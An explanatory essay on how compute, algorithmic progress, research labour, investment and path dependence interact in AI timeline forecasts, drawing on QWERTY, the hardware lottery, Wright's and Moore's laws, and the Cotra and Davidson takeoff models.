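# How compute, resources and decisions interact in AI development timelines, and why forecasts struggle with it

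## The drivers of AI timelines and how they interact

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated capability. It is usually a probability distribution. For example, a forecaster might give a 10% chance by 2028, a 50% chance by 2033 and a 90% chance by 2060. The capability is often artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Forecasters also predict when AI will reach narrower milestones, such as the full automation of coding.

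Published AI forecasts differ by decades, partly because their questions are worded differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. But people with similar training, the same data and the same definition still disagree widely, partly about what causes AI progress and how those causes affect one another. A forecaster who projects each cause separately can get the wrong date and be too confident in it.

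### The drivers

A driver is anything whose level or growth changes the date an AI milestone is reached. The most familiar driver is training compute, the computation used to train a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, and the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP.

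Experiment compute is the computation that researchers use to test ideas, rather than for the final training of a model. It can be much larger than the compute used for final training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs.

Algorithmic progress means improvements in methods that achieve the same capability with less compute. It is hard to separate from improvements in data, because better filtering of training data also reduces the compute needed for a given capability.

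Research labour produces new methods. Until recently, people did this work, and headcount at leading AI companies has grown two- to threefold a year. AI systems now do part of the research, so AI labour is a driver too. Its supply depends on how capable the models are and on inference compute, the compute a company sets aside for running them.

Most of the money for researchers and chips comes from investors, so budgets depend more on expectations than on sales. Forecasts influence those expectations. Sarma and colleagues note that optimistic forecasts attract funding and talent, which may speed up AI development. The supply of chips and electricity limits how much compute the money can buy in a given year.

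Decisions by companies and governments affect all of these drivers. A company can pause a training run, a government can restrict chip exports, and a town can refuse a data centre. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects that local opposition stopped in the first three months of 2026.

### Effective compute

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result, so forecasters often combine the two into one quantity called effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a company uses four times the compute, and its new methods need half as much compute for the same result, its effective compute has grown eightfold. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) gave an early estimate that the effective compute available to the largest AI experiments grew by a factor of 7.5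 million between 2012 and 2018. Raw compute accounted for a factor of 300,000, and better algorithms accounted for the remaining factor of 25.

Effective compute is convenient enough that *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses it as the core input to AI development. However, *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out that any figure for effective compute depends on the chosen measure of performance, because a new method may save a lot of compute on one test and little on another. Estimates of the yearly gain from algorithms range from under threefold to tenfold, depending partly on how much of the training process they cover.

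The multiplication also implicitly assumes that an algorithmic gain is worth the same at any scale. But Cunningham and colleagues discuss findings that algorithmic progress has been faster for large models than for small ones. They also describe an extreme case in which algorithms help only as long as there is enough compute to exploit them. In that case, if compute stops growing, capabilities eventually stop improving too, however good the new algorithms are.

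### A worked example

Counting in doublings is easiest because doublings of compute and doublings of algorithmic efficiency add up. Suppose a capability needs 24 more doublings of effective compute, and compute and algorithms each contribute 2 doublings a year, a fourfold annual gain from each that is not far from the measured rates. Together they give 4 doublings a year, so the capability arrives in 6 years.

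Now suppose chips become scarce and compute growth falls to 1 doubling a year. The new date depends on how quickly the algorithms improve.

| Case | Compute, doublings a year | Algorithms, doublings a year | Total | Years to reach 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Compute slows, algorithms unaffected | 1 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Compute slows, algorithms slow in proportion | 1 | 1 | 2 | 12 |

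The same chip shortage causes a delay of two years in one case and six in the other. Even a perfect forecast of chip supply would not be enough to determine which delay to expect, because that also depends on how much algorithmic progress relies on compute. One reason to think it does rely on compute is that researchers need chips to test their ideas.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out a real version of the 12-year case. They measure capability by the time horizon, a metric from the research organisation METR that gives the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. In their model, experiment compute is the only input that limits algorithmic progress. Given that time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates between 2019 and 2025, the model implies that halving the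 growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. When they used OpenAI's own spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028, the forecast date for AI completing one-month tasks at a 50% success rate moved from 2029 to 2033.

As far as human labour goes, the assumption affects this result less than one might expect. With human researchers added as a second input and staff growth left unchanged, halving compute growth cut time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But the model excludes by construction the possibility that AI labour keeps algorithms improving while compute stalls. If that happened, 8 years would be a better estimate than 12, and even 8 might be too long.

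### Why correlation widens the range

Dependence between drivers also affects how sure a forecaster should be. Suppose that the estimate for each driver's growth has a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1 doubling a year. The standard deviation of the sum is

√(1² + 1² + 2ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between the two. If the drivers are independent, ρ is 0 and the result is 1.41. A bad year for compute may then coincide with a good year for algorithms, and the errors partly cancel. If the drivers move together perfectly, ρ is 1 and the result is 2.

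The central estimate in the earlier worked example is 4 doublings a year. If the drivers are independent, the range within one standard deviation is 2.6 to 5.4 doublings a year, which puts arrival between 4.4 and 9.3 years from now. If the drivers move together, the range widens to 2 to 6 doublings a year, and arrival to between 4 and 12 years from now. Nearly all of the added uncertainty is on the late side, because a drop in the growth rate delays arrival by more than an equal rise brings it forward.

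Two drivers can be correlated even if neither affects the other. A fall in investment would cut both chip purchases and hiring, and Whitfill and colleagues think it plausible that compute and labour would slow together for this reason. The correlation could in principle also be negative. If scarce chips pushed researchers towards methods that use less compute, the forecast errors would offset each other and the forecast range would narrow.

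### Feedback loops, bottlenecks, thresholds and lock-in

"Interaction" covers several different relations, and arguments about timelines often slide from one to another.

In a feedback loop, growth in one driver has effects that speed up or slow down that same driver. Better algorithms make more capable models, and more capable models help researchers find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call this the core feedback loop. They measure its strength using elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1% change in another, with everything else fixed. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. For instance, if 1% better algorithms raised capabilities by 0.8%, and 1% higher capabilities raised the rate of discovery by 0.5%, the loop's strength would be 0.4. In a slower loop, better models bring in revenue, which pays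 for more compute, which is used to make better models. Feedback can also slow progress, as when each discovery leaves only harder ones to find.

A bottleneck is a scarce input that limits progress however much the other inputs grow. If AI systems write the code for ten times as many experiments, but the company has only enough chips to run as many as before, most of the extra code is useless. How much a bottleneck slows progress depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. A chip shortage slows progress less if careful thought can replace experiments.

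Algorithms can also contain bottlenecks. If two necessary steps each use half the compute, reducing one step's compute to zero only doubles overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model training more than others. They think this is likely to produce growth spurts, which may stall once the parts that improved less use most of the compute.

A threshold is a point at which the whole system starts to behave in a different way. To find it for algorithmic progress, Cunningham and colleagues hold human labour and compute fixed and add up all the feedback from existing algorithms to the discovery of new ones. If the total elasticity is below 1, the growth rate falls towards zero as algorithms improve, unless something else keeps growing. At exactly 1, growth is exponential. Above 1, the growth rate keeps rising for as long as the total stays there. A rise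 in the total from 0.7 to 0.9 therefore brings the date forward somewhat, while a rise from 0.9 to 1.1 turns slowing growth into accelerating growth. Their rough calibration puts current feedback below the threshold, though apparently getting stronger.

Fast progress is weak evidence that AI has crossed such a threshold, though people tend to treat it as a sign. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a similar number, which compares the strength of feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. In that model, higher baseline research productivity speeds up progress without making it self-amplifying. A system can also cross the threshold before anyone sees an acceleration, and the crossing isn't tied to a particular level of capability.

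Lock-in occurs when leaving an earlier choice has become too costly, even if a better option exists. The economist Brian Arthur modelled how this happens. In AI, *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) describes how more powerful hardware, larger models, growing demand and expanding software ecosystems reinforced one another. A company that wanted to pursue a method ill-suited to today's chips would have to do without much of the existing software, hardware and expertise. Such feedback often creates lock-in, which can persist after the feedback stops. Data centres, for example, remain in place after the boom that paid for them ends. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, attributes a good deal of inertia to such long-lived and expensive assets.

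### Path dependence, uncertainty and sensitivity

Path dependence means that an outcome depends on the order and timing of earlier events as well as on present conditions. It is a broader concept than lock-in. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) uses "path dependence" for the way past decisions shape later ones, and "lock-in" for the processes that make a particular choice hard to reverse. One of its examples is how companies release models. Meta and DeepSeek published their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), while OpenAI kept GPT-4 behind an interface, and each policy has affected how others can adopt and govern the technology. These choices may have lasting effects even if the companies can still reverse them.

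Path dependence is easily confused with ordinary uncertainty about the future. In the worked example, suppose compute growth drops to one doubling a year for two years and then recovers, while algorithms progress as before. The capability arrives half a year late whether the slump comes at the start or in the fourth year. Because the delay is the same either way, a forecaster who does not know whether the slump will happen faces ordinary uncertainty rather than path dependence.

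A forecast can be sensitive to a parameter even when the order of events plays no part in the calculation. If the capability needs 30 doublings instead of 24, the forecast moves from 6 years to 7.5. Real models can be much more sensitive than that. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" model dates AGI by comparing projected compute with estimates based on the human brain. Sarma and colleagues note that modest changes to its biological assumptions can shift the date by decades.

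A slump creates path dependence only if it changes more than the timing of later progress. For example, an early slump might push researchers towards methods that need little compute while the field is still choosing its tools. A slump of the same depth and length would only delay progress if it came after companies had filled their data centres with chips for compute-intensive methods. AI would therefore develop differently depending on when the slump came, and the current totals of compute and algorithmic efficiency would not show this difference.

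### Why the interactions are hard to learn

AI has developed only once, and nobody can rerun the last decade with half the chips to see how progress would have changed. AGI would also be a one-time event, so there are no resolved forecasts of it to learn from. The drivers of progress also grew together, which makes it hard to tell from the trends what each contributed. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, use a growth rate of roughly threefold a year for each of staff, experiment compute and algorithmic efficiency.

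The most useful records are private. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much of their research budgets AI companies spend on running AI systems for research. The companies also hold the internal productivity figures and logs of code changes that Sarma and colleagues count among the most informative evidence on AI's role in AI research.

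## Path dependence in theory and in the history of technology

AI is too young for many of its early choices to have played out over decades, but economists have studied path dependence in older technologies since the 1980s. The usual starting point is Brian Arthur's model in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), which showed that chance events can lock an economy into one technology, even if it is not the better one. His earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), goes through the argument step by step.

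### Arthur's model

Two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Adopters arrive one at a time, as their old equipment wears out. Each picks whichever technology offers them the greater benefit at that moment and keeps it permanently. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order.

The payoff from adopting a technology has a fixed part, which depends on taste, and a part that grows with the number of people who have already adopted it. The second part often grows because makers and users learn from experience, but it can also grow because users need to connect with one another. *Path Dependence*, an entry in the EH.net encyclopedia of economic history, gives the example of railway gauges. A gauge is worth more to a railway if more of its connecting lines use the same gauge.

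Suppose two technologies, A and B, compete. Each is worth 10 to people who prefer it and 6 to people who don't, plus 1 for each earlier adoption. The first adopter follows taste. Later, if A has 7 adopters and B has 3, someone who prefers B would get 6 + 7 = 13 from A and 10 + 3 = 13 from B. A lead of 4 therefore cancels taste, and we can assume that people follow their taste in a tie. If A has 8 adopters and B still has 3, A is worth 14 to that person and B is worth 13, so even people who prefer B choose A. Everyone after them does too, and A's lead grows with each adoption.

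So only the lead matters. It starts at zero and moves up or down by one with each new adopter until one technology is 5 ahead. If each adopter is equally likely to have either taste, this takes 5 × 5 = 25 adoptions on average, with a standard deviation of 20. In one market out of 16, the first five adopters all have the same taste and decide the outcome immediately.

A's chance of winning is 50% at the start, 60% if the first adopter happens to prefer A, and 90% once A leads by 4. After lock-in, no single adopter makes any difference. If A's supporters had stronger tastes and held out until B led by 10, A's chance at the start would be two in three. So an observer who knows everyone's tastes and payoffs can work out the odds but can't predict the winner. The order of arrival depends on what Arthur calls "small events", which are events outside the observer's knowledge.

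Lock-in depends on payoffs that rise with adoption. If they stayed constant, everyone would choose by taste and the market would split about evenly. If they fell, as when a country runs out of good sites for hydroelectric dams, any technology that got ahead would become less attractive and lose its lead. In both cases the early accidents average out. Even rising payoffs don't guarantee lock-in, since two technologies can share a market if the gains from experience level off.

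Reversing a lock-in gets more expensive with time. Just after A's lead reaches 5, a subsidy slightly above 1 would win back B's natural customers. Once A leads by 55, the subsidy would have to exceed 51.

### QWERTY

The best-known historical case is the typewriter keyboard, which David (1985) brought into economics in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*. Milwaukee printer Christopher Latham Sholes filed for a typewriter patent in 1867. His machine's metal arms swung up to hit the paper from below and tended to jam when a typist struck keys in quick succession. Sholes spent about six years rearranging an alphabetical keyboard to reduce the jams. The firearms maker Remington took on the manufacturing in 1873, and its mechanics finished the layout.

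QWERTY's early lead was small. David estimates that the United States had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Rival makers soon found ways to do without the jamming arms. Some sold a layout called "Ideal", whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main producers of these machines without jamming arms began to offer QWERTY as well.

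David's explanation starts with touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s on Remington's keyboard. A typewriter was worth more to an office if typists knew its layout, and typists gained more from learning a layout that many offices used. Each new user therefore lowered the cost of the system for the next. Retraining typists was expensive, while manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, so manufacturers adopted the layout typists already knew. David calls these conditions technical interrelatedness, economies of scale and quasi-irreversibility of investment, respectively.

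David concluded that the industry had standardised too early on the wrong system. His main evidence was a rival keyboard layout that August Dvorak patented in the 1930s. According to David, US Navy experiments in the 1940s had shown that retraining typists on it paid for itself within ten days of full-time work. He offered the case as an illustration and left open how much of the economy works this way.

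In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak's layout. They retold the argument in *Typing Errors* (*Reason* magazine, 1996), after tracking down a copy of the Navy's study of the two layouts. The Navy had retrained 14 typists on Dvorak machines, and after 83 hours their average speed had risen 75%, from 32 to 56 words a minute. Another 18 typists, given extra QWERTY training, gained only 28%. But the study compared the first and last tests for the Dvorak group, and the averages of the first four and last four tests for the QWERTY group. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that starting from the average of the first four tests, instead of the first test, hid almost half of the QWERTY group's improvement. Dvorak also owned the patent on his layout, and Earle Strong, who later tested the keyboards for the US government,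 reported that Dvorak had run the Navy experiment himself.

In Strong's test, ten typists needed well over 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed on the new layout. They then continued training alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill, and the QWERTY typists improved faster. The groups were small, but the comparison is fairer than the Navy's. Liebowitz and Margolis also cite studies of hand and finger movements that put the difference between the layouts at a few percentage points. The new layout probably never had the large, obvious advantage that made QWERTY such a striking example.

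Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, go further and argue that QWERTY was a very good design for its machine. Letters whose arms sat next to each other seldom occur together in English. Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, at about 145,000 words, contains only 146 such pairs, compared with 2,358 if the same machine used Dvorak's layout. They conclude that QWERTY was not a historical accident.

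That seems right about the origin of the layout, but it doesn't explain why QWERTY persisted after typewriters no longer had arms that jammed. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, had earlier read his evidence as strong support for David and Arthur's view that QWERTY was path dependent. Arthur thought that the most common case in practice did not match his model of chance arrivals. In that case, people adopt a technology because it suits the conditions of the time, and by the time those conditions change, skills and equipment depend on the old choice.

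### Three degrees of path dependence

Much of the quarrel over QWERTY comes from using one term for different claims. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, distinguish three degrees:

- **First degree:** an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm, as when a country settles on one side of the road to drive on.
- **Second degree:** the choice turns out worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this at the time.
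- **Third degree:** people knew or could have found out that another option was better, and had a feasible way to get it, yet the worse option won.

Liebowitz and Margolis regard the first two as commonplace and doubt that the third happens often. They use another of Arthur's examples, in which all adopters are alike. The first adopter earns 10 from A and 4 from B, but B improves faster and is the better choice if more than 30 people will adopt. Arthur expects everyone to choose A, because nobody gains by going first with B. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that if people can foresee a large market, and all of them benefit from its final size, they can all choose B from the start. If only one investor foresees it, that investor can buy the rights to B, subsidise the early adopters and recover the money from later ones. A mistake therefore lasts only if somebody knows enough to correct it but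 would not profit from doing so.

The contest between video formats fits their view. Sony's Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years, but VHS overtook it within months of launching there. The larger VHS cassette allowed the longer recordings that buyers wanted. People nevertheless often cite Betamax as the better product that lost through bad luck. Some laboratory evidence also supports their view. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), a blog post, describes a 2009 experiment by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, who looked for markets that stay with an inferior product and found none. However, laboratory subjects do not have factories or years of training to lose by switching.

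This dispute is about whether markets fail to use knowledge that somebody has. For a forecast, what matters is the delay, and a field that spends ten years on a slow method reaches the milestone late whether or not anyone could have known better. Second-degree path dependence can therefore change the date, and Liebowitz and Margolis accept that it is common. First-degree path dependence mostly affects which design wins, but it could also shift the date somewhat. Liebowitz and Margolis judge paths by the wealth they create, and the method that creates the most wealth may not reach a given capability soonest. Third-degree path dependence matters most to someone who wants to change the date, because it implies that a better path is known and feasible.

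Suppose again that a capability needs 24 doublings of effective compute, and that a field starts with a method that yields 3 doublings a year. Another method would have yielded 4 a year and reached the goal in 6 years instead of 8. Switching takes a year, during which the field makes no progress, but all earlier gains carry over. If researchers discover the better method after 2 years and switch, they reach the goal 7.5 years after the start. If they discover it after 4 years, switching saves no time, because 4 years on the old method, 1 year of retooling and 3 years for the remaining 12 doublings also add up to 8. If they discover it any later, it makes sense to stay with the slower method. Even though nobody has made a foolish decision, the capability then arrives two years later than it would have if the field had started with the faster method.

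### The hardware lottery

AI may already have gone through a delay of this kind. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title to describe cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Its main example is neural networks, which lost out for decades until the available hardware and software suited them.

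Most of the ideas needed for neural networks existed early. Researchers invented backpropagation, the procedure that works out how to adjust a network's weights, in 1963 and again in 1976 and 1988. Convolutional networks, a design suited to images, date from 1982. But the standard computer chip, the CPU, works through instructions in sequence and passes data to and from memory through a single channel. Training a neural network consists largely of multiplying big grids of numbers, and a suitable chip could do many of those calculations at the same time. On CPUs, networks with many layers used up the memory bandwidth, so researchers could not train them. The rival approach, symbolic AI, used hand-written logical rules, which ran well on CPUs and in the popular programming languages LISP and Prolog.

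Graphics chips (GPUs) changed this. Engineers had developed them for video games and animation, which, like neural networks, require many simple calculations in parallel. In the 2000s researchers began to train neural networks on them. Hooker compares two papers on recognising cats in images. A Google paper from 2012 used 16,000 CPU cores, and a paper from the following year used two CPU cores and four GPUs.

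Some researchers had already argued in essays from the early 1980s that neural networks needed massively parallel hardware. Several groups built specialised machines, but most were designed mainly for logic programming, and there was no consumer market to pay for better ones. Ordinary chips were also improving so fast that a special design could soon be out of date. The delay looks closer to Liebowitz and Margolis's second degree of path dependence than to their third, because the few people who knew roughly what they needed had no affordable way to get it until gamers had paid for its development.

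It is harder to say how much the luck with graphics chips affected when neural networks succeeded. Google's 2012 result shows that they could also be trained on CPUs, though this was far more expensive. Without the games industry, neural networks would probably still have succeeded, but later.

Hooker worries that the same thing is happening to today's unconventional ideas. Capsule networks, an alternative design for computer vision, run reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs and Google's AI chips. When Hooker wrote, a new chip typically cost $30–80 million and took two to three years to develop. Manufacturers also needed each chip to stay in use for more than three years, so they designed for methods that already worked. A poor result on current hardware is therefore weak evidence against a method, though it isn't evidence for the method either. Hooker concedes that it is hard to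 model whether an idea would have succeeded on different chips. There may be a faster way to reach advanced AI that nobody can afford to test. It is also possible that the current approach is unusually fast, and that progress will slow if the next step needs a method that runs badly on today's chips.

### Simultaneous discovery and smooth trends

David counts Sholes as the fifty-second man to invent the typewriter. Cases like this support the view that accidents have little effect on when a technology is invented, because if many people reach the same idea independently, losing any one of them makes little difference. Arthur traces the argument back to Friedrich Engels, who thought that without Napoleon someone else would have filled his place.

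Backpropagation was invented three times, which seems to fit the pattern of simultaneous discovery, but reinventing it did not make neural networks practical any sooner because the hardware was still missing. Charles Babbage designed a programmable computer in 1837 and never built it, partly because he couldn't get parts made precisely enough. Others rediscovered its main principles a century later, when they had the tools to make them work. When several people can make the same discovery, losing one of them need not upset a forecast, but a shortage of some other input the invention needs still can.

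Smooth long-run trends are stronger evidence because they cover the tools too. *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (2018) cites improvement rates from 3.1% to 65% a year for different technologies, each roughly constant over time. *The real cost of sequencing* describes the long trends in computing as the sum of many S-shaped curves. Each technology improves slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off, and newer ones keep the overall trend going. On this view, a forecaster doesn't need to know which design will win, because the trend continues either way.

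Even when a technology improves steadily, path dependence can affect how fast it improves. At 65% a year, a tenfold improvement takes under 5 years, while at 3.1% it takes about 75. If an early choice commits a field to a technology that improves slowly, progress may look just as smooth but arrive decades later. Some of the smoothness may also come from people working to a schedule, since chip makers used Moore's law to plan their research. And if a trend held while investment and production kept growing, we can't infer from it what would happen if that growth stopped.

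### Wright's law and Moore's law

That last question separates two standard ways of describing how technologies get cheaper. In 1936 Theodore Wright published a paper on the cost of aeroplanes. As *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) notes, he considered only better manufacturing of a fixed design, but later researchers extended the idea to technology in general. Under Wright's law, also known as the experience curve,

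cost = a × x⁻ᵇ,

where x is cumulative production, meaning everything made so far, a is a constant, and b measures how strongly experience lowers cost. Each doubling of x lowers cost by the same percentage. If b is 0.32, for example, each doubling lowers it by about 20%.

Gordon Moore observed that the number of transistors on a chip grew exponentially with time. In its general form, Moore's law is

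cost = c × e⁻ᵐᵗ,

where t is time, c is the starting cost and m is the rate of decline. Production does not appear in the formula.

The difference also matters for Arthur's model. Under Wright's law, a technology improves as it is adopted, so an early lead is self-reinforcing. Under Moore's law, a technology gets cheaper even if nobody buys it, so an early lead brings no such advantage.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six such laws on the costs of 62 technologies. They used hindcasting, which meant fitting each law to the data up to a past date, forecasting later costs, and comparing the forecasts with the actual costs. Wright's law did best, but *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that its advantage over Moore's law was slight. The two laws' forecasts usually erred in the same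 direction and by similar amounts.

The reason is mathematical. Suppose cumulative production grows exponentially at rate g, so that x = x₀eᵍᵗ. Putting this into Wright's law gives

cost = a × x₀⁻ᵇ × e⁻ᵇᵍᵗ,

which is Moore's law with m = bg. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) uses this equivalence to reconcile the evidence for the two laws. As long as production grows exponentially, cost data can't tell us whether experience or time is responsible. Causation may also run the other way, because lower prices raise demand and therefore production. The same paper cites work by the economist William Nordhaus on the basic statistical problem of separating learning from technical change that comes from outside.

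The two laws predict different costs if production is cut. Suppose an industry has made 100 units so far, 50 of them in the past year, and its cumulative output has been doubling every year. Each doubling lowers cost by 20%, and cost today is 100. The table shows the results four years later.

| Output from now on | Cumulative output after 4 years | Cost under Wright's law | Cost under Moore's law |
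|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps doubling | 1,600 | 41 | 41 |
| Stays at 50 a year | 300 | 70 | 41 |
| Falls to 25 a year | 200 | 80 | 41 |
| Stops | 100 | 100 | 41 |

Under Wright's law, an industry that stayed at 50 units a year would need 30 years, instead of 4, to bring its cost down to 41. Under Moore's law, the lower output would make no difference. For a single technology, cost under Wright's law depends only on the total produced, so extra production later can make up for a pause. Lasting effects are more likely when technologies compete and one gains experience that the other would have gained.

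Neither law is likely to hold exactly after a deep cut. Laboratories can keep working while factories stand idle, but engineers learn some things only by making the product. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* cites a finding that supports Moore's law, which ties progress to time: the law has held even where the number of patents did not grow exponentially. But patents measure effort only loosely and don't measure production.

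The same comparison can be made for AI, with compute in place of production. Under Wright's law, m = bg, so halving the growth rate of compute, g, eventually halves the rate of improvement, m. This corresponds to the 12-year case in the earlier chip-shortage example, while Moore's law corresponds to the 8-year case, in which algorithms improve regardless. The two laws are also hard to tell apart in the AI data. The difference matters a good deal to a government that restricts chip exports to slow AI development elsewhere, because the resulting delay would be much longer if something like Wright's law holds.

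## Simulation models that link the drivers

### Cotra's separate curves

The best-known early model of AI timelines treats progress much as Moore's law does, as something that happens with time. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological-anchors report has one curve for the money a developer would spend on a single training run, one for the number of FLOP a dollar buys, and one for the gain from better algorithms. Multiplying them gives the effective compute available in each year:

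effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic gain.

Cotra compared this with a probability distribution for the compute needed to train transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution. The distribution combined several guesses, including one based on the computation a human brain performs while growing up and another based on the computation in all of evolution. If 30% of the distribution lies below the compute a developer can afford in some year, the model gives a 30% chance of transformative AI by then. Cotra's median date was 2050. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, later built a similar model with a different estimate of the compute needed.

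Because each curve depends only on the date, no curve can affect another. In these models, better AI does not attract more money or help researchers improve chips and algorithms. A rush of spending does not raise chip prices, and a chip shortage does not slow algorithmic progress. In the earlier chip-shortage example, these models always give 8 years rather than 12.

This was a reasonable simplification in 2020, when AI did hardly any research and earned little money. A forecaster can also build some of the feedback into the curves, for example by making spending rise faster in later years. But the model can't show how the date would change if the feedback were weaker or were interrupted.

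### An equation for algorithmic progress

Later models replace the curve for algorithms with an equation from the economics of growth, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and ∝ means "is proportional to". E is the research input, which can stand for people, AI labour, experiment compute or the money that pays for them. The exponent λ measures how much extra input helps. If λ is 0.7, doubling the input makes research only 62% faster, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how much harder further gains become as algorithms improve.

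Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate unless research input rises to make up for it.

If research input grows at a steady rate because companies keep hiring and buying chips, the growth rate of efficiency settles at λ/β times that of the input. With β = 1 and λ = 0.7, an input that doubles twice a year produces 1.4 doublings of efficiency a year. A steady curve like Cotra's can therefore be right only while research input keeps growing at the same pace.

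Now suppose AI does the research, so research input grows in proportion to efficiency. Replacing E with A makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β), so each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). With β = 1 and λ = 1.2, this factor is about 1.15, and each doubling comes sooner than the one before. With λ = 0.7, it is about 0.81, and progress slows down. The threshold is λ = β. This is the same threshold that Cunningham and colleagues place at a total elasticity of 1, because the exponent on A in the original equation is now 1 − β + λ.

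The table shows how far apart the cases end up if the first doubling takes a year in each of them.

| λ (with β = 1) | Growth rate multiplied at each doubling by | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.15 | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 0.81 | 6.5 years | 30 years |

The difference is small early on. The second doubling takes about 10 months in the fastest case and 15 in the slowest, and measurements of algorithmic progress are noisy enough to miss a gap of that size.

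The calculation also overstates the feedback loop, because research needs experiment compute as well as labour, and better algorithms don't by themselves add compute. Suppose research input is the square root of AI labour times experiment compute, and compute stays fixed. Doubling efficiency then raises research input by only 41%. Even with λ = 1.2, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 0.76, which is below the threshold. The answer therefore depends at least as much on how well labour can replace compute as on β and λ, and the models below differ on this point.

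### Three loops with different lags

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops through which AI can speed up its own development: a software loop, in which AI improves algorithms; a chip-technology loop, in which AI designs better chips; and a chip-production loop, in which AI and robots build more chips. Each loop takes a different length of time to complete.

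The software loop is the fastest. New code can run on chips that a company already owns, although some improvements take effect only after the company trains a new model. Better chips have to be manufactured first, and they help only as companies buy them. In *GATE*, Epoch AI's economic model, better software raises the effective compute of the whole existing stock of chips, while better hardware raises only that of new purchases.

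Chip production is the slowest loop. A chip factory takes 1.6 to 2.2 years to go from construction to production, and its specialised machines come from suppliers that also expand slowly. AI could make chip design much faster, since design is mostly intellectual work, but it would need capable robots to speed up factory construction as much.

These lags limit how much a loop can affect a near-term forecast. A loop that produces one doubling every three months yields 16-fold growth in a year, but if each doubling takes two years, growth is only 1.4-fold a year. A chip-production loop could therefore sustain itself and still have little effect on the date of a milestone three years away. The chip-production loop matters more if the software loop runs short of compute, because progress then has to wait for new chips.

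### Davidson's Full Takeoff Model

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) estimates the compute requirement as Cotra does and adds feedback. It divides AI software research and hardware research into many tasks. As effective compute grows, AI can do more of these tasks, and humans do the rest. The model combines AI and human labour with experiment compute to get the research input. It then uses an equation like Jones's to convert this input into better algorithms and chips, which raise effective compute again.

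The speed of the transition depends largely on the effective-compute gap, the ratio between the effective compute AI needs to do all of the tasks and the amount it needs to do 20% of them. If effective compute doubles four times a year, as in the earlier worked example, crossing a 10,000-fold gap takes 3.3 years and a 100-million-fold gap takes 6.6 years. These figures exclude any acceleration from AI's own research.

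A wider gap makes the transition more gradual, but it doesn't always delay full automation. If the requirement for full automation stays the same, a wider gap means that partial automation starts earlier. AI then has longer to speed up research, so full automation can arrive sooner.

The growing difficulty of finding new ideas and the bottleneck of tasks that AI can't yet do both limit progress in the model. Automating half the tasks therefore gives much less than half the benefit of automating them all.

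Davidson's model sets investment by a rule under which spending grows at a moderate pace until AI can do enough tasks for investors to notice its value, then faster until it reaches a ceiling. Nobody in the model plans ahead, so spending responds to advances in capability but not to the expectation of them. This fits poorly with an industry whose investors pay mostly for future results.

The compute requirement influences the date most, and nobody can measure it directly. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets users change the parameters and shows a Monte Carlo analysis, which runs the model on 10,000 random draws of parameter values and reports the spread of results. A second analysis changes only the compute requirement, giving it a more aggressive distribution.

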